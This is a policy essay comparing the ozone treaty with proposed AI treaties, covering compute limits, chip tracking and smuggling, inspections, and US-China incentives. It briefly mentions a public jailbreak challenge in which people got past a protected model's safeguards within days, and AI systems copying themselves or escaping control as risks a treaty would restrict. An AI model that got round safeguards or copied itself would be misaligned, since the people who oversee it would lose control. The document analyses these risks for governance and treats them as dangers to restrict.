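The declaration required little of developers and governments. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support outside testing "where appropriate". They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, but the declaration doesn't specify when they should do so. Governments and companies agreed to publish test results in a standard format and to explore whether they need a joint system for reporting serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak.

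A weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention covered only research and monitoring, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Test results that outsiders can compare could play a similar role for AI. Unlike the Canadian version, the later text of the Paris Call lists verification among its urgent priorities. But the United States, which pushed hard for limits on CFCs, has not done the same for AI, even though the companies leading the race are based there.

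The United Nations has started work on shared scientific advice, which also helped the ozone talks. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. That deadline is very ambitious, since governments took more than two years to agree on CFC limits even after the discovery of the ozone hole.

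### Washington and Beijing

The American government has openly treated AI as a contest. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*. In early November 2026, Reuters reported, President Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" had to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

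These remarks are compatible with some safety rules, but not with many that would slow American companies down. They also make American caution depend on what China does, much as Anthropic's stricter measures depend on what its competitors do. If China takes the same view of the United States, each country could keep waiting for the other to act first.

China has been more supportive of international institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. The Chinese government emphasises the UN's role and developing countries' access to the technology. A country can support these aims more easily than it can accept a limit on its own most advanced models, especially if it is trying to catch up. China's support for institutions therefore doesn't show that it would agree to slow down.

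US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worthwhile, but it probably required little sacrifice, since neither leader would want to hand that decision to a machine. It also gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

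## Which parts of the ozone treaty could be rebuilt for AI?

The ozone treaty controlled a product that few companies made. It penalized non-members through trade, paid poorer members, and let governments tighten the limits as evidence came in. Researchers have proposed an AI counterpart for each of these features, and two proposed treaties contain most of those counterparts.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, contains a full draft treaty with 15 articles. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, instead recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could keep building more powerful models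 as long as public auditors found the risk acceptable.

Both proposals sort models by how much computation goes into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; inspectors must approve runs above 10²² | Audits for every model above a threshold |
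| Who sets the limits | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | National AI safety institutes |
| Research | Bans on some work on algorithms and chips | No ban |
| Chips | All but small clusters go into monitored facilities | Sellers and cloud companies report transfers and customers |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Each member pauses risky projects on its own territory |

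The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the first proposed treaty would allow. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a model dangerous, and other proposals set their first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

### Chips as the control point

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control them at the factory. Governments can't watch every programmer, but advanced AI needs specialised chips, which few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print these processors. China is developing its own supply chain.

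The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and intelligence agencies could probably locate those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

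Smugglers already move chips in large numbers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate was 140,000. That many H100s working together could complete a training run at the draft's upper limit in about two hours. In 2025, American prosecutors charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

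A treaty might allow less chip smuggling than the export controls do. China's government has little reason to stop chips from coming in today, but as a member it would have promised to help. CFCs were smuggled under the ozone treaty too, and in 1997 its members agreed to require import and export licences. Chip smuggling could do more harm, though, because one hidden stock might be enough to train a dangerous model, while a smuggled cylinder of CFCs does only a little damage.

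Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, whereas a kilogram of CFC-11 does as much damage now as it did in 1987. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

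The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They concede that a handful of people working on a different approach might need only ordinary computers. The conditional treaty has no such ban, so its threshold would have to keep falling, covering more developers every year.

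### Substitutes

New refrigerants let people keep their refrigerators, and the closest counterpart in AI is a system built for one job. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let developers keep working on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The technical body could exempt such projects from the computing limit. Companies could also keep selling access to existing models.

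Building narrow AI systems instead of superintelligence would preserve many of AI's benefits, since a hospital that wants to read scans faster doesn't need a superintelligence. DuPont's customers could accept a replacement for CFCs because they wanted cold food and didn't much care which gas produced it. But investors in the leading AI companies are paying for systems that can do almost any job, and a narrow system can't replace those.

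A general system that people could prove safe would be a better substitute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a plan to build one by extracting the algorithms that a neural network has learned and proving mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Many developers treat this goal as out of reach.

Grey and Segerie list identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Dugoua's research suggests the alternatives needn't be ready in advance, because most of the work on CFC substitutes came after the treaty. A binding limit on AI would likewise give companies a commercial reason to look for safe designs. But AI researchers, unlike the chemists of 1987, still disagree about which approaches are promising.

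The plan to keep existing models running also looks weaker now. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. About a year later, OpenAI confirmed that its Astra model had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. A treaty signed today would probably also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

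### Denying chips and markets to outsiders

Members of the ozone treaty stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it. The AI equivalent would be a ban on selling chips to non-members. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could normally buy chips from one another, but officials would refuse most sales to non-members. The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter, even among members, because a country could join, build its own chip factories and then leave. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

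A threat to cut off chip supplies to non-members would be fairly credible, for the same reason that the ozone treaty's ban on CFC trade with non-members was. An outsider with enough chips could undo the benefits of everyone else's restraint, so members would want to cut off its supply even at some cost to their own companies.

Another option is to restrict trade in AI products. Scholefield and colleagues report that Robert Trager and others have proposed an international organisation that would certify countries for enforcing common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict this trade with uncertified ones. The restrictions would matter to a developer with many foreign customers, but they would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

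An AI treaty would also need penalties for members that cheat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking their licences to use chips, or designing chips that shut themselves down when their owners exceed a limit.

A chip ban would hurt most countries badly, but it would affect the United States and China, the two that matter most, much less. The United States is home to Nvidia and the leading developers. China already faces American chip controls, so the threat of a ban would add little. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. But China retaliated when the United States raised tariffs in 2025. Offering to relax the chip controls might work better, though it would help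 China catch up if the deal later collapsed.

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let members sabotage or bomb data centres if sanctions failed, including those of countries that never joined. Members would promise not to treat "measured" strikes as provocations, but a nuclear-armed target outside the treaty would not have made that promise. For smaller countries, this arrangement is closer to Bostrom's institution that compels every state than to Barrett's self-enforcing treaty.

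### Sharing the benefits

The Multilateral Fund paid the extra costs that poorer countries faced in giving up CFCs. Most AI proposals offer access to technology instead of cash. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and this kind of benefit-sharing to be the two most promising incentives for joining. The proposals are usually modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which 191 states have accepted limits on weapons in return for help with nuclear power, medicine and farming.

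An AI treaty could also offer cash. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that developers buy permits for computing power at auction, with riskier projects needing more permits. The revenue could pay for AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. One objection is that a permit market treats units of computation as interchangeable, as a carbon market treats tonnes of emissions. A hundred training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP use as much computation as one run of 10²⁶, but the single large run is much more likely to produce something new and dangerous. It would therefore have to cost more, and nobody knows how much more.

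Countries without leading developers would give up little by accepting limits, so paying them should be affordable. But giving them chips instead of money would spread the technology that members were trying to control. Nuclear suppliers have made a similar mistake. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Remote access to models in monitored data centres would be safer, because members could withdraw it.

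No fund could compensate the United States or China for giving up a chance at superintelligence if their leaders believed it would bring lasting military dominance. Each country would have to gain enough from the other's restraint to justify its own.

### Danger signs and adjustable limits

Ozone scientists could measure chlorine in the air, and governments adjusted the treaty's limits as the evidence changed. Scher and colleagues propose a similar process for AI, in which a technical body would test the medium-sized models that members could still train, to track how capable a model can be for a given amount of computation. If that capability rose, the body could lower the limits. Its director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

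However, computation is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The conditional treaty relies on tests during development, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. Small changes to a prompt's wording can alter a model's score. The UK's AI safety institute has written that such tests can't certify a system as safe.

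In one example from Finke's paper, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Luca Righetti, a researcher whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommends starting from evidence that would persuade a sceptical government. A model that fails a biology exam probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help would be much more convincing. If the trial showed that the model helped, it could alarm governments before anyone had suffered harm, as the ozone hole did. But it would cover only one danger and wouldn't show whether people could keep control of the model.

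Finke says a treaty might also directly restrict three other AI abilities: copying itself without help, doing a large share of today's mental work, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The details would be contentious because developers would have a strong incentive to argue that their latest model fell just short of the threshold.

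### Checking compliance from outside

Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China by sampling air in South Korea and Japan. An AI training run releases no such chemical, but it uses a great deal of electricity and produces heat. Scholefield and colleagues identify four ways of checking compliance. From most to least feasible, they are customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into chips.

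Satellites and power records can reveal a large data centre, but they give only clues about whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could learn more by rerunning some of the declared work to check the operator's records. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. Scher and colleagues expect that secure monitoring devices inside the chips would take two to five years to develop.

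A serious weakness in the proposed AI treaty's rules for surprise inspections is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council unanimously approved the inspection, and the council's first members would be those two countries. By contrast, South Korea and Japan could sample the air for ozone-depleting gases without China's permission.

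In practice, each superpower would rely heavily on its own spies and on whistleblowers, who could get asylum under the draft. These methods have a mixed record. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. Defectors exposed the programme only after it had run for many years, and a secret AI project might need far less time.

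Governments could start with easier measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of tracking all AI chips now and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Like the Vienna Convention, which didn't reduce CFCs, these steps wouldn't slow AI down, but they would make a later limit easier to verify. Each year of untracked sales adds to the chips that somebody could hide.

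### Ending the limits, or leaving them

The ozone treaty's limits never expire, which makes sense because few people want CFCs back. Many people would want to resume AI development once it was safe, so an AI treaty needs a way to relax its limits. Finke looked for precedents, but none of the treaties surveyed specifies a condition that would end it entirely. They mostly specify how a member can leave.

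| Treaty | How a member can leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, after a minimum period | Japan, whose notice ended the treaty |
| NPT, 1968 | By citing "extraordinary events" | North Korea, though many members don't recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | By citing "extraordinary events" | The United States |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | A year's notice, after four years | Nobody |
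| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A year's notice, after three years | The United States, twice |

Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk best, though it is harder to verify. A period without AI accidents would be simple to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one deliberately.

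Finke recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The ozone talks went in the opposite order, with governments committing to research first and limits later, but Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for that.

Scher and colleagues would instead keep their treaty in force indefinitely. The choice determines who benefits from a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse, whereas Scher and colleagues' treaty would let either superpower veto any relaxation, even after the danger had passed. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date also lets developers prepare to speed up as soon as the limits end.

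Finke and Scher et al. also disagree about withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. But a member that withdrew would already have data centres, so its rivals would get only four months' warning. Scher et al. would require 12 months' notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters. That would solve the problem if the country complied, but a government determined to race would be unlikely to do so.

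### Who would have to join first?

In the trade-penalty model, joining becomes worthwhile once enough other countries have joined. For AI, which countries join would matter more than how many. Suppose a country gains 3 units by avoiding the limits, but loses 10 units times the members' share of the world's chip supply if they ban chip sales to it. It should join once that share exceeds 30 per cent, even if there are only a few members.

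The real tipping point is probably much higher, because a country outside the treaty can buy from any supplier that hasn't joined. The first members would need to include nearly all the important suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea (a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need) and China. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because most governments don't recognise it as a state, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.

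China and the United States would also have to join because of their own AI developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

A small first group could also negotiate faster. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut.

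An AI treaty could be written to take effect only after both superpowers and the main chip suppliers had accepted it, so that none of them risked anything by ratifying early. Kyoto's ratification rule gave Russia a veto, and this rule would give the United States and China vetoes too. They effectively have vetoes already, since no AI treaty could work without both countries.

A chip ban would bring in the smaller countries, but it could not push both superpowers past the tipping point. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. That is most plausible if the race is a stag hunt, and even then each government needs enough confidence that the other is holding back. Verification would therefore give the superpowers a reason to cooperate, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did for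 other countries.

### Forgone benefits and concentrated power

Limits on AI would delay new medicines and other advances, and some people would die who might have lived. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. A smaller risk could also justify the delay. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Critics can reasonably doubt that a pause would do this, because it might push research into secret projects or end before anyone had learned how to make AI safe.

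The draft AI treaty could also concentrate power. Governments would monitor researchers and know where nearly all the chips were. The United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and their amendments would bind every other member. The ozone treaty gives developing countries a real say in adjustments.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might then control a superintelligence. That is a strong reason to prevent such a monopoly, but it doesn't justify giving two governments sole control over the rules. The draft could give other members votes on amendments and still allow quick decisions in an emergency.

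### Which precedent fits?

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, prefers a framework of voluntary commitments that governments update regularly. She would add independent testing, mandatory incident reports and political bodies that could impose consequences. The best argument for this approach is that governments are much more likely to sign a flexible agreement than to ban their own most advanced projects, and they could strengthen it later.

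But the Paris Agreement lacks the consequences Palacio wants. Voluntary commitments are also better suited to climate change, where each tonne of emissions a country cuts helps a little, than to preventing a catastrophe that one reckless developer could cause.

Scher and colleagues take most of their precedents from arms control. Arms control suits a contest between two powers that distrust each other. Wasil and colleagues also found that inspections had been vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies. Yet several works that Hatz reviewed stress how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies play a much larger part in AI, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has led governments to agree on the danger. Arms control is also fragile. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, which has since expired.

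Wagman (2026) argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that finance is a better model. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, experts review how well each country applies them, and countries that fall short face growing costs. More than 120 countries have adopted its rules on cryptocurrency without lengthy treaty ratification. A similar system for AI could work well for countries that depend on foreign chips and markets, but it would be harder to use against the United States or China. Catching most offenders may also be enough for money laundering but not for superintelligence.

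Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, suggests disease control as a model for managing AI risk. The comparison is useful for accidents, since a system that escapes control in the US or China could harm the other country, and both would benefit from an early warning. The two governments could share such warnings without agreeing on who should lead in AI. But disease control offers less guidance on how to stop a race, because countries don't compete to develop pathogens for profit.

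Grey and Segerie doubt that climate experience, including the ozone treaty, transfers easily, because AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. These are good reasons not to copy the ozone treaty's slow timetable, but weaker reasons to reject its trade rules, which could work on any country that needs imported chips. For the United States and China, arms control is the closer precedent, because neither can count on a third country to make the other comply.
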